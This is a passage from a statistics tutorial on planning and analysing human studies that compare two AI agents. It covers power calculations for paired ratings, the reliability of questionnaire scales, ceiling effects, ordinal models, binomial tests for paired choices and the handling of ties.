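The 7.85 comes from two points on the bell curve, 1.96 and 0.84. In a large study, t must exceed 1.96 to be significant. For t to exceed 1.96 80% of the time, its average must be 0.84 higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. That average is d_z × √n, so d_z × √n must be 2.80, and squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85. The extra 2 people compensate for having to estimate the standard deviation from the sample. For 90% power, 10.5 replaces 7.85.

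The table applies the formula to a d_av of 0.25, the effect in the running example, with different correlations.

| Correlation r | SD of differences | d_z | Power with 60 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.52 | 0.20 | 32% | 203 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 48% | 128 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 85% | 53 |

A between-subjects study would need roughly 250 people per group, or 500 in total, to detect the same difference. In general, a paired study needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a between-subjects study needs in total, a formula the 2016 post takes from a textbook by Maxwell and Delaney. At r = 0 the paired study needs half as many people, only because each person gives two ratings. At r = 0.5 it needs a quarter as many, and at r = 0.8 a tenth. The saving in effort is smaller than the saving in people, since each person in a paired study has to try two agents.

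The running example has 48% power because, if the true difference is 0.3 points, repeated studies of sixty people would produce t values centred on about 1.94, and slightly fewer than half of them would exceed the cut-off of 2.00. For the same reason, calculating power from the observed difference adds nothing to the p-value. Any study that just misses significance will appear to have had just under 50% power. The 48% is useful only as the chance, which the team could have calculated beforehand, that a study this size would detect a true difference of 0.3 points.

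For the same reason, the team shouldn't plan its next study around the observed d_z of 0.25. The true value could plausibly be 0.5, which would require 34 people, or 0.125, which would require about 505. Lakens warns that sample sizes calculated from earlier results are as uncertain as those results, and that published effects tend to be too large because journals favour significant results. It is safer to start from the smallest effect of interest. If the team decides that 0.3 points is the smallest difference worth acting on, it should use 0.3 in the formula regardless of what the last study found.

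The team still has to guess r, and a small pilot study gives only a rough estimate. With 20 people and an observed r of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. For a d_av of 0.25, the study would need about 235 people at the lower limit and 60 at the upper. Without better information from similar studies, it makes sense to plan with a value towards the lower end, even though the study may then be larger than necessary. Averaging several questionnaire items can also reduce the number of people needed. In the earlier example with measurement error, the one-item study would need about 229 people for 80% power and the five-item study about 90.

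### What has to be roughly normal

The p-value from a paired t-test is exact if the differences between paired ratings are normally distributed, even if the ratings themselves are not. With a reasonably large sample, it is enough for the mean difference to be approximately normal across repeated studies. Differences between whole-number ratings on a 7-point scale are never exactly normal, because they can only be whole numbers from −6 to 6, but the average of sixty such differences is usually close to normal. It also helps that two skewed sets of ratings often have fairly symmetrical differences, because both are skewed in the same direction.

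Derrick and White's simulations support this for small samples. The paired t-test kept its false positive rate near 5% in nearly every setting, with as few as 10 pairs. The main exception was 10 pairs with both sets of answers clustered at one end of the scale, where the test was too cautious and the rate fell to between 2% and 4%. However, in every simulation with no real difference, both sets of answers had the same distribution. This makes the differences symmetrical, which is the easy case for a t-test. Strongly skewed differences in a small sample could move the rate further from 5%.

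Even with sixty people, one extreme answer can change the result of the test. Suppose one person in the running example gave A a 7 and B a 1 instead of rating them the same. The mean difference would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, the standard deviation would rise from 1.2 to about 1.45, and t would drop from 1.94 to about 1.07. The team shouldn't automatically delete that person's ratings. The person may have misread the scale, but B may also have insulted them, in which case the low rating is among the most useful data in the study.

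The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which would fail if participants discussed the agents before rating them. Each pair must also come from the kind of unit, such as a person or an article, that the team wants to generalise to. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, recommend pairing scores by input when two systems summarise the same articles, because some articles are harder than others. An interval from that analysis describes how the systems would compare on other articles, but it doesn't account for which people did the rating. A later section covers studies in which both people and tasks vary.

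Finally, averaging treats every step on the scale as equal, so moving from 3 to 4 counts as much as moving from 6 to 7. The next section covers whether that is reasonable.

### Wilcoxon and permutation tests

Researchers who doubt that their ratings are normally distributed often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It discards differences of zero, ranks the rest by absolute size, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. A six-point preference for B therefore counts more than a one-point preference, but not necessarily six times as much.

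The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the null hypothesis that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. This differs from the paired t-test's null hypothesis, so the test isn't just a t-test with fewer assumptions. Unequal steps on the rating scale are still a problem, because *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* notes that ranking the differences assumes, for example, that the gap between pain levels 4 and 5 is equivalent to the gap between 8 and 9.

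In extreme cases, the tests can give very different answers. Suppose 45 people rate B one point higher than A and 15 rate it three points lower. The mean difference is zero, so t is zero. The Wilcoxon test leans towards B but is far from significant, with p at about 0.35. A test that counts only which agent each person rated higher would strongly favour B, by 45 to 15. All three results are correct, but the tests give different weight to the minority's strong dislike of B. The team should decide how much that dislike matters before choosing a test.

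With ordinary data, the choice of test matters much less. Meek, Ozgur and Dunning (2007), in *Comparison of the t vs. Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test for Likert Scale Data*, simulated 27,850 small data sets on five- and seven-point scales, with 5 to 15 answers each. When there was a real difference, the t-test did at least as well as the Wilcoxon test in almost every case. This evidence is indirect because they tested single answers against a fixed value instead of paired differences, but Derrick and White found similar results with pairs. In one of their settings with 10 pairs, the t-test detected a real difference 40% of the time and the Wilcoxon test 30%. With 30 pairs, the figures were 91% and 90%.

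The Wilcoxon test lost power in the small samples partly because it discards ties, and people often give two agents the same rating. Pratt's version includes ties when assigning ranks and then drops them. It detected the difference 42% of the time with 10 pairs. A team that wants a rank-based test should probably use Pratt's version and say so, since software packages differ in how they treat ties.

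A permutation test also uses the mean difference but doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If the labels A and B made no difference, each person's two ratings could just as well have been the other way round. The test therefore randomly keeps or flips the sign of each person's difference, calculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. For the running example it would be close to 0.06, like the t-test's. The null hypothesis again includes symmetry around zero, so the test still makes an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

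Published studies of language models use both the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test. *Would you be impressed*, a study of chatbot conversations, applied paired t-tests to 7-point ratings with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when there are several tests. *PsyAgent* (2026), a project on human-like agents, reports a Wilcoxon p-value next to d_z and a bootstrap interval for the mean difference. The interval can exclude zero when the p-value is above 0.05, or include zero when the p-value is below 0.05, because the Wilcoxon test doesn't test the mean difference. For sixty people and a 7-point scale, a paired t-test with its confidence interval is a sensible default, and a permutation test is an easy way to check the result.

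## What questionnaire scales do to a measured difference

In the running example, each person gives each agent a single rating. A perception scale instead combines the answers to several related questions, called items, usually by averaging them. On a trust scale, people might rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the agent is honest, that it knows its limits, that its advice is sound and that they would act on it. Someone who answers 5, 6, 4 and 6 gets a trust score of 5.25. For a negatively worded item, such as "I felt I had to check its answers", researchers subtract the answer from 8 before averaging, so that a higher number always means more trust.

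### Reliability and the number of items

Psychologists usually treat a score as the sum of a true score and random error. The true score is the average a person would get if they could answer the same question many times afresh. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard definition of reliability:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

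If an item has a reliability of 0.60, 60% of the variation in people's answers reflects consistent differences between them and 40% is random error. Researchers estimate reliability by asking people the same questions twice or by measuring how closely the items correlate with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which most papers report, uses the second method.

"True" here only means consistent. A generous rater scores every item highly, so generosity counts as part of the true score and raises the reliability. Reliability also depends on who takes part. Krajcsi points out that a measure will be less reliable among university students than in a more varied group of the same age, even with the same amount of error, because students differ less from one another.

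Averaging several items keeps the true score and lets some of the errors cancel. With four comparable items, the error variance falls to a quarter, so a reliability of 0.60 becomes 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40/4), or about 0.86. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses this for any number of items, k:

reliability of k items = k × reliability of one item / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one item)

Two items would give 0.75 and eight would give 0.92, so the first few extra items help most. Items are comparable if they measure the same thing equally well and their errors are independent. Four paraphrases of one question don't have independent errors, because a person who misreads one will probably misread the others.

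Random error makes a standardised effect size smaller, as in the previous section's example. The observed d_av equals the error-free d_av times the square root of the reliability. Suppose the single rating in the running example has a reliability of 0.60, and the team replaces it with the average of four comparable items. If the errors in the two agents' scores are independent, the results change as follows.

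| | One item | Four items |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reliability of each agent's score | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Correlation between the two sets | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| d_av | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| d_z | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| People needed for 80% power | 128 | 53 |

The agents are the same in both columns, but with four items instead of one, d_av is a fifth larger and the study needs fewer than half as many people. Answering three more questions about each agent takes a participant perhaps a minute, which is much easier to arrange than recruiting 75 more people. The gain would be smaller if the single rating were already very reliable.

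### Detecting a difference and telling people apart

A team may also want to know which people prefer B, perhaps to offer it only to them. The obvious measure is each person's difference score, their rating of B minus their rating of A. If both sets of ratings have the same variance and the same reliability, and their errors are independent, then:

reliability of the difference = (reliability − r) / (1 − r)

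Again, r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Subtraction removes the consistent variation that the two scores share but leaves the errors in both. If the scale has a reliability of 0.85, the difference has a reliability of 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 when r is 0.5 and 0.15/0.30 = 0.50 when r is 0.7.

A higher correlation therefore makes the difference score less reliable, even though it makes a paired t-test more powerful, as the previous section showed. The table shows both effects for a scale with a reliability of 0.85 and a d_av of 0.25.

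| Correlation r | Reliability of the difference | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 128 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 78 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 40 |

In the last row, the true difference between B and A is the same for everyone, so the observed differences vary only because of error. Researchers therefore can't use these scores to identify people who like B more than others do. But a benefit that is the same for everyone is easy to detect on average, so this study needs the fewest participants.

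Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found this pattern in well-known psychology experiments. In one, 47 people pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it, and they were slower when those arrows pointed the other way. They took the test twice, about three weeks apart. Response times had a reliability of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the slowdown, which is the difference between them, had a reliability of only 0.40. In another experiment, people identified either a large letter or the small letters that formed it. They were consistently faster with the large letter in both sessions, but the estimated reliability of individual differences in this advantage was zero.

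Krajcsi argues that reliability and power can move in opposite directions without paradox, because reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while the power of a t-test depends on their sum. For example, a true variance of 2 with an error variance of 1 gives the same ratio as 4 with 2, but the sums are 3 and 6. Adding items improves both reliability and power because it reduces error. Recruiting a more uniform group increases power but lowers reliability.

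A clear average advantage for B doesn't justify claims about individuals. Suppose the team wants to know whether talkative people favour B more strongly. The difference score has a reliability of 0.50 and a talkativeness questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, so a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.40 × √(0.50 × 0.80), or about 0.25. The team would need about 120 people to detect it instead of about 47. Low reliability also makes differences between groups, such as older and younger users, look smaller. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* criticises earlier papers for suggesting that it matters only for differences between individuals.

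### Ceiling effects

More items can't help much if people want to give a higher rating than the scale allows. Suppose both agents in the running example were much better, so that people wanted to give A 6.5 on average and B 6.8, with the same standard deviation of 1.2. About a third of people would want to rate A above 7, and over 40% would want to rate B above 7, but they could only answer 7. Ignoring rounding, the mean scores would be about 6.23 and 6.41, and the difference would fall from 0.30 to 0.18 points. The standard deviation would also fall, to about 0.8, so d_av would drop only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23. If the agents were better still, d_av would shrink further.

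The lower standard deviation can make the result look more precise than it is. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* found that a stronger ceiling effect moved the mean difference towards zero and narrowed its confidence interval. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is too small to matter, then tended to favour equivalence. A team whose smallest effect of interest is 0.3 points could therefore conclude with some confidence that B's advantage is too small to matter, when the scale's upper limit had kept the ratings from showing its full size.

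Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, encountered a similar problem with an exercise-coaching chatbot. Over six weeks, thirteen people used an empathetic version, a standard version and a version instructed not to be empathetic. They rated their intention to follow its advice on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were 4.23, 4.33 and 4.36 respectively. The researchers say that uniformly high ratings limit statistical power, though with thirteen people the power would have been low anyway.

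If a scale has a ceiling, a small pilot study will usually reveal it, because many participants will choose the top score. The team can then set harder tasks or make the top of the scale more demanding, for example by labelling it "the best assistant I have ever used". It can also ask participants which agent they prefer, since someone who would give both the top score may still have a favourite.

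### Unequal steps and ordinal models

Averaging also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) gives the example of a six-point fluency scale, on which the distance from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" may not equal the distance from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent".

Ordinal models use only the order of the ratings. A common version, the ordered probit model, resembles Thurstone's model of choice. It assumes that each person has a continuous impression, drawn from a bell curve, and that thresholds divide the range of impressions into ratings. Setting the standard deviation of the impressions to 1:

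probability of a 6 = Φ(upper threshold − quality) − Φ(lower threshold − quality)

If the thresholds on either side of a 6 are at 0.5 and 1.5, an agent with a quality of 0 gets a 6 from 24% of people and an agent with a quality of 0.3 gets a 6 from 31%. The model estimates the thresholds and the qualities together from the data, so the steps between ratings can differ in size. A mixed-effects version also allows for generous and harsh raters and for texts or tasks that tend to get higher ratings.

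Howcroft and Rieser compared an ordinal mixed-effects model with a linear one, which treats the ratings as evenly spaced numbers. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of computer-generated text and used the results to simulate studies comparing two systems. They simulated 100 studies for each combination of 50, 100 or 500 texts per system, 3 or 10 ratings per text, and true differences ranging from a quarter of a scale step to a whole step. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect the difference, especially when the difference was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts per system, it had about as much power as the linear model had with 100.

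This comparison favours the ordinal model, because an ordinal model generated the data. The main simulations also always included a real difference, so they don't show either model's false-positive rate. And they cover many texts with a few ratings each, so a team with sixty people and two ratings per person shouldn't expect an ordinal model to halve the sample it needs. Howcroft and Rieser's advice about clear instructions carries over more easily. In one of their data sets, clearer instructions had made raters agree more closely, which helps whichever model the team uses.

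Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers can produce false positives, missed differences and even reversals, in which the option with the lower underlying average gets the higher mean rating. They also find that averaging several items doesn't reduce these problems, so perception scales are no safer than single questions. On the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2018), Kruschke gives an example in which a t-test and an ordered probit model of the same star ratings rank two films in opposite orders.

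A ceiling on the rating scale can reverse a difference, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people's impressions of A average about 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while their impressions of B average 6.7 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scale stops at 7, many people who like B can't rate it as highly as they would otherwise, but those who dislike it can still give low scores. The mean scores are then about 6.5 for A and 6.0 for B.

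The mean isn't obviously wrong here. The ordinal model puts B ahead by assuming that impressions follow a bell curve and inferring from this how much B's admirers like it, but the team can't observe any impression above 7. If the team mainly wants to avoid unhappy users, A is the better agent under either analysis.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, suggest checking whether one whole distribution of ratings lies above the other before comparing means. Their example is an invented survey in which Marines and college students say how often they feel sad. The table shows cumulative percentages: for each answer, the share of people who gave that answer or a lower one.

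| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, Marines | 30% | 55% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| First case, students | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Second case, Marines | 40% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Second case, students | 5% | 17% | 36% | 80% | 100% |

In the first case, the Marines' percentage is higher at every point before the last, so students are sadder on average whatever numbers the researchers assign to the five answers, as long as the numbers keep the answers in order. In the second case, the order switches at "often" because many Marines are never sad and many are always sad. Comparing means would hide this switch. Schnuerch and colleagues provide a formal test, but a table like this is a good start for comparing two AI agents.

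### When means are good enough

Several studies suggest that comparing mean ratings often works well. De Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, simulated studies with independent groups, using 98 pairs of rating distributions. The t-test and a rank-based test differed in power by more than ten percentage points for only a few pairs, and neither had a false positive rate above 8%. But they measured false positives only with two groups drawn from exactly the same distribution, so they couldn't detect the problem that arises when two agents are equally good on average but one divides opinion. Derrick and White's support for the paired t-test has a similar limit. They converted simulated impressions into ratings using almost evenly spaced thresholds, and they recommend the test on the assumption that the categories are equally spaced.

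De Winter and Dodou's simulations also include a case in which the means reflect little of the difference between two groups. One group's ratings clustered at 3 and 4, while the other's were more spread out, with 40% at 5 and 15% at 1. The means were 3.54 and 3.70. Even with 200 people per group, the t-test failed to detect a difference 71% of the time, and the rank-based test 9% of the time.

Studies that fit both linear and ordinal models to the same real data report mostly matching results. *Are Caption Metrics Broken* (2026) found the same significant effects on quality ratings of video captions with a linear and an ordinal mixed model. *An Intervention to Promote Sustainable and Inclusive Eating Behaviors*, a study in Italian schools, added ordinal models partly because parents' ratings on one scale showed a marked ceiling effect. The main findings still held, but the p-value for one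 of the weaker results rose to 0.055.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues that researchers who study how people use computers should adopt ordinal models, while *A Brief Introduction on Latent Variable Based Ordinal Regression Models* finds no broad consensus and says the choice often depends on the question. For the running example, the team could reasonably use the paired t-test as its main analysis and an ordinal mixed model as a check. If few people use the ends of the scale and opinions of the two agents are about equally spread, the two analyses will probably give the same answer. If they don't, the team should look at the distribution of ratings to find out why before it reports a winner.

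### How long the scale should be

Researchers have long disagreed about the best number of scale points. De Winter and Dodou cite recommendations ranging from as few as two or three to as many as seven to ten. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three scales directly in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order. The items came from six collections and included answers to open-ended questions, summaries and possibly toxic statements.

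Reliability in this study means how consistently the raters distinguished the items, not how consistently a questionnaire distinguishes people. The average of all twelve raters had a reliability of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse, with raters in place of questionnaire items, gives reliabilities of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single rater. The average of twelve raters can therefore be highly reliable even when each rater alone is much less so. For the open-ended answers on the 0–5 scale, the panel's reliability was 0.899, which implies about 0.43 for one rater.

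The choice of scale made little difference to the panel, though it mattered somewhat more when the researchers compared people with automated judges. But raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers, not how many answers people could choose from. It doesn't show that five whole-number options are as good as a hundred. For a seven-point scale with several items, changing the number of items is probably more useful than changing the scale, since the average of four whole-number answers can already take 25 different values.

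### Rating many traits at once

Many studies ask about several traits, such as trust, warmth, competence and usefulness. If agent B scores higher than agent A on all four, the differences may be separate effects or may all reflect one general impression of B. The second would be a halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgments of specific qualities. Someone who enjoyed talking to B may rate it as more competent without having noticed anything about its competence. Subtracting each person's score for A from their score for B removes their general enthusiasm for AI agents, but not a halo that applies only to B. High reliability doesn't rule out a halo, because a halo makes people's answers to different items agree more closely.

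A low correlation between participants' warmth and competence difference scores (B minus A) is weak evidence that they distinguish the two traits, because measurement error also lowers the correlation. If both difference scores have a reliability of 0.50 and their errors are independent, they will correlate at only about 0.50 even when warmth and competence reflect exactly the same impression. The team could get better evidence from an experiment that adds factual errors to an agent's answers without changing its tone. If participants distinguish the traits, competence ratings should fall more than warmth ratings. If both fall equally, participants are probably reporting one overall impression.

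Testing many traits also increases the chance of a false positive. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 19% for four tests and 40% for ten. If the traits are correlated, the chance is lower but usually still above 5%.

The Holm procedure keeps the chance of at least one false positive across several tests to at most 5%. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, they compare the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.010 for trust, 0.015 for warmth, 0.040 for competence and 0.060 for usefulness, trust passes at 0.0125 and warmth at 0.0167, but competence fails at 0.025, so only trust and warmth count as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction would use 0.0125 for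 every test and keep only trust. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) planned to average four agreement questions into one score and apply a Holm correction to four follow-up tests.

In the exercise-coaching study, participants reported their step counts and answered three questions after each conversation, plus 14 questions every week. Their intention to follow the advice and their confidence in being able to do so developed more favourably over time with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one (p = 0.031 and p = 0.047). A Holm correction for just the four measures taken after each conversation would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125, so neither result would be significant, though both are reasonable to test again. It is usually better to name one main outcome in advance and present the others as exploratory.

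### Borrowed questionnaires

Researchers often adapt a scale developed for a different technology by changing a few words. In the exercise-coaching study, Li, Liang and colleagues replaced "computer system" with "chatbot" in a standard usability questionnaire. They also shortened existing scales for trust and engagement, which kept the surveys manageable for people filling them in for weeks. But a questionnaire that works for office software may not work for a chatbot, even with the wording changed. They measured trust by asking whether the chatbot had been reliable, ethical and sincere. "Reliable" could mean that it gave correct advice or that it always replied, and some people may not think a chatbot can be sincere at all.

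Shortening a scale also makes it less reliable. If twelve comparable items have a reliability of 0.90, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.75 for four of them. A team that adapts a scale should report the exact wording and estimate its reliability again. It should also ask a few pilot participants to explain their answers, because Cronbach's alpha can be high even when people misunderstand the questions.

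### How rating can affect the choice that follows

In the running example, people rate both agents before choosing one. Someone who has just given A a 5 and B a 6 may choose B partly to be consistent. A long questionnaire could have a larger effect by drawing attention to certain qualities. After twelve questions about warmth, a person may choose the warmer agent even if they would otherwise have chosen the one that answered faster. The ratings and the choice would then agree more closely than if the team had collected them separately.

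The size of this effect for AI agents is an open question. A team could test it by randomly assigning half the participants to choose first and rate afterwards, but sixty people are too few. If 50% of one half and 70% of the other preferred B, the difference could easily be chance. With a small sample, it makes more sense to ask the most important question first. If that is which agent people prefer, they can have both conversations, choose an agent and then rate each one. The ratings will then rely on memory, and the choice may influence them.

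## How many paired choices are needed, and when they beat ratings

In the running example, 36 of the 60 people chose agent B and 24 chose agent A. Choices are easier to analyse than ratings because there is no need to average points on a scale whose steps might differ in size. But a choice shows only which agent a person preferred, not by how much, so a study of choices often needs more people than a study of ratings, and how many more depends on how noisy the choices are.

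### The exact binomial test

If the population has no overall preference, each person's choice is like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that exactly k of n people choose B is then:

probability of k choices for B = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. For 36 out of 60, the formula gives 3.1%. The exact binomial test adds the probabilities of all results at least as uneven as the observed one. The chance of 36 or more choices for B is 7.75%, and the chance of 36 or more for A is the same, so p is 0.155.

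Because the number of choices is a whole number, the p-value changes in jumps. It is 0.052 for a 38 to 22 split and 0.027 for a 39 to 21 split, so B needs 39 of the 60 choices, or 65%, for a significant result. If people had no preference, only 2.7% of studies this size would be significant, instead of the intended 5%. This stricter threshold somewhat reduces the test's power in small studies.

Wilson's method, which uses a normal approximation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 71% for the share who prefer B. The exact method, which uses binomial probabilities directly, gives a slightly wider interval of 46.5% to 72.4%, and both intervals include 50%.

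### From the preference margin to the number of people

To find how many people a study needs to detect a preference margin δ (the share minus one half), count a choice for B as 1 and a choice for A as 0. When the share is near one half, these values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the standard error of the share is 0.5/√n. As with the t-test, 80% power requires the true effect to be 2.80 standard errors from zero:

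δ = 2.80 × 0.5/√n, so n = 1.96/δ²

For 90% power the effect must be 3.24 standard errors from zero, and n = 2.63/δ². (The 1.96 here is 7.85/4. It matches the familiar cut-off on the bell curve only by coincidence.)

| Share who prefer B | Margin δ | People for 80% power | People for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 784 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
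| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. The exact test needs slightly more people than these figures because it is conservative. With sixty people, it reaches 80% power only if about 69% of the population prefers the same agent.

Lee gives the same formula and suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 votes for 90% power. However, the 95% interval for 28 wins out of 50 is 42% to 69%. If the true share were 69%, about 73 votes would be enough, and if it were 42%, the other model would be better. A pilot this small can show that one model is far ahead, but it is too imprecise to set the sample size when the models are close. As with ratings, it is safer to base the sample size on the smallest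 effect of interest, such as a 55% share if the team wouldn't switch agents for less.

### How large margins are in practice

Whether studies typically need dozens of votes or thousands depends on the margins between real models. Lee estimated these margins from human votes in Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. The analysis covered the 34 Arena model pairs with at least 200 non-tied votes and 15 pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows the number of votes needed for 90% power.

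| | Arena margin | Votes needed | MT-Bench margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |

Most of these comparisons were easy. In the median Arena pair, one model won 82% of decisive votes, and 26 votes would usually be enough to detect that. Six of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) were harder, with margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which would take about 506 decisive votes to detect. Lee's introduction gives 500 votes as the number needed for all margins up to 0.10, but a pair with a margin of exactly 0.10 needs only about 263. On MT-Bench, 3 of the 15 pairs were this close, and their median margin of 0.037 would take 1,878 votes to detect.

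These are very few pairs. Lee's 95% interval for Arena's 10th-percentile margin runs from 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to needing about 810 votes at the lower end and 76 at the upper. Lee also finds that clear contests tend to attract more votes, so the pairs are unrepresentative. A team comparing its current agent with a modest update should expect a margin closer to the 10th percentile than to the median.

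Lee also concludes that a fixed set of questions makes models easier to tell apart than Arena's open-ended requests, but the evidence is mixed. At equal numbers of votes, the typical MT-Bench pair gave a stronger test result, and preferences varied less from question to question. But the margins in the table are slightly smaller for MT-Bench than for Arena, and close pairs were about as common. On Arena, nearly every vote is on a new request, so the variance of a single vote depends only on the overall share of votes each model wins, and variation between requests can't reduce power by itself.

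Lee extended the analysis to other data and found margins of 0.10 or less in 14% of comparisons of AI-generated images and 41% of comparisons between coding models. These percentages are rough because the analyses included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, and ten votes can easily split 6 to 4 when the true share is 75%.

Shaib and colleagues were more optimistic about news summaries, concluding that judgments on 50 articles are enough to establish which of two systems people prefer. They collected judgments on 100 articles, drew 1,000 smaller samples from them, and checked whether the preferred system in each sample matched the one in the full set. This tests how well part of the data predicts all of it, not how well it predicts judgments on new articles. In one comparison, judges preferred one system by 54% to 46% across the full set. If the articles are independent, a split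 at least that uneven would arise by chance about 48% of the time. When the judges had to imagine monitoring the news for important world events, the same system's share fell to 47%, which could also be chance. Fifty judgments are far too few to detect a preference as small as 54%, though they are plenty to detect one of 75%.

### What to do with ties

Suppose the team had offered a "no preference" option, and 24 people chose B, 16 chose A and 20 had no preference.

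Dropping the ties leaves 40 choices, of which 24 (60%) are for B, with a p-value of 0.27. Splitting the ties gives each agent ten more votes, so B has 34 out of 60, or 57%. A split tie always adds exactly half a vote to each side, so it doesn't vary like a coin toss, and it would be a mistake to enter 34 out of 60 into the binomial test, which would give a p-value of 0.37. With the correct standard error, the test statistic is (24 − 16)/√40, or 1.26, the same as when the ties are dropped, so splitting ties changes the reported share but not the evidence about which agent is better.

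Ties increase the number of people the team must recruit. Detecting a 60% share among decisive answers takes 196 such answers, so the team needs 294 people if a third of them have no preference. If 65% have no preference, as Petrova and colleagues found for questions about trust and safety, the team needs 560.

Lee discards ties and describes the results as a best case, because every remaining vote is as informative as possible about which model is preferred. Splitting the ties instead lowered the 10th-percentile margin in this analysis from 0.133 to 0.105, and counting them all against one model lowered it to 0.093. Lee calculates that these margins require 186, 300 and 385 votes, but the planning formula gives about 149, 238 and 304. The formula also overstates how much splitting ties increases the number of votes needed, because it treats half-votes as if they varied as much as decisive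 ones.

A third approach is to model the ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two agents' strengths. Both predict more ties between closely matched agents, which can help when there are many agents to rank. With only two agents, either model can fit the three counts exactly, so the data can't be used to test its account of ties. The Davidson model then gives the same relative strength as dropping the ties, so it implies that 60% would choose B if everyone had to choose. The Rao–Kupper model implies 57.5%.

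The best way to handle people with no preference therefore depends on why they have none. In the threshold account, the people who abstain are those whose choices would have been closest to coin tosses, so letting them abstain removes noise. Suppose the average felt difference is 0.25 times the comparison noise and the third of people with the smallest felt differences abstain. B would get 63% of the decisive choices, and the study would need about 163 people in total, compared with about 200 if everyone had to choose. If a third abstain for unrelated reasons, such as boredom, B's share stays at 60% and the study needs about 300 people.

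Evidence from Arena supports both accounts. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs and 21.1% among those with margins of 0.10 or less, as the threshold account predicts. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties were about 1.35 times as likely on requests that were very easy or had objective answers. In its three data sets, ties made up 30–40% of votes, and rating systems that ignored ties predicted later results 1–3% more accurately. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models fitted Arena's ties poorly, with errors above 10%. Letting the tendency to tie differ between pairs of models cut the error about a hundredfold.

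People also seem to disagree about when to declare a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), annotators judged 175 pairs of conversations. They agreed with one another 47.4% of the time when ties counted and 65.1% of the time on cases with a clear winner. Chance agreement is more likely with two options than with three, but the gap remained after correcting for this.

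In the running example, the team should report how many people preferred A, how many preferred B, and how many had no preference, then test only the counts for A and B. All three counts are needed because if a third of people had no preference, 60% of those with a preference is only 40% of everyone.

### What a graded answer adds

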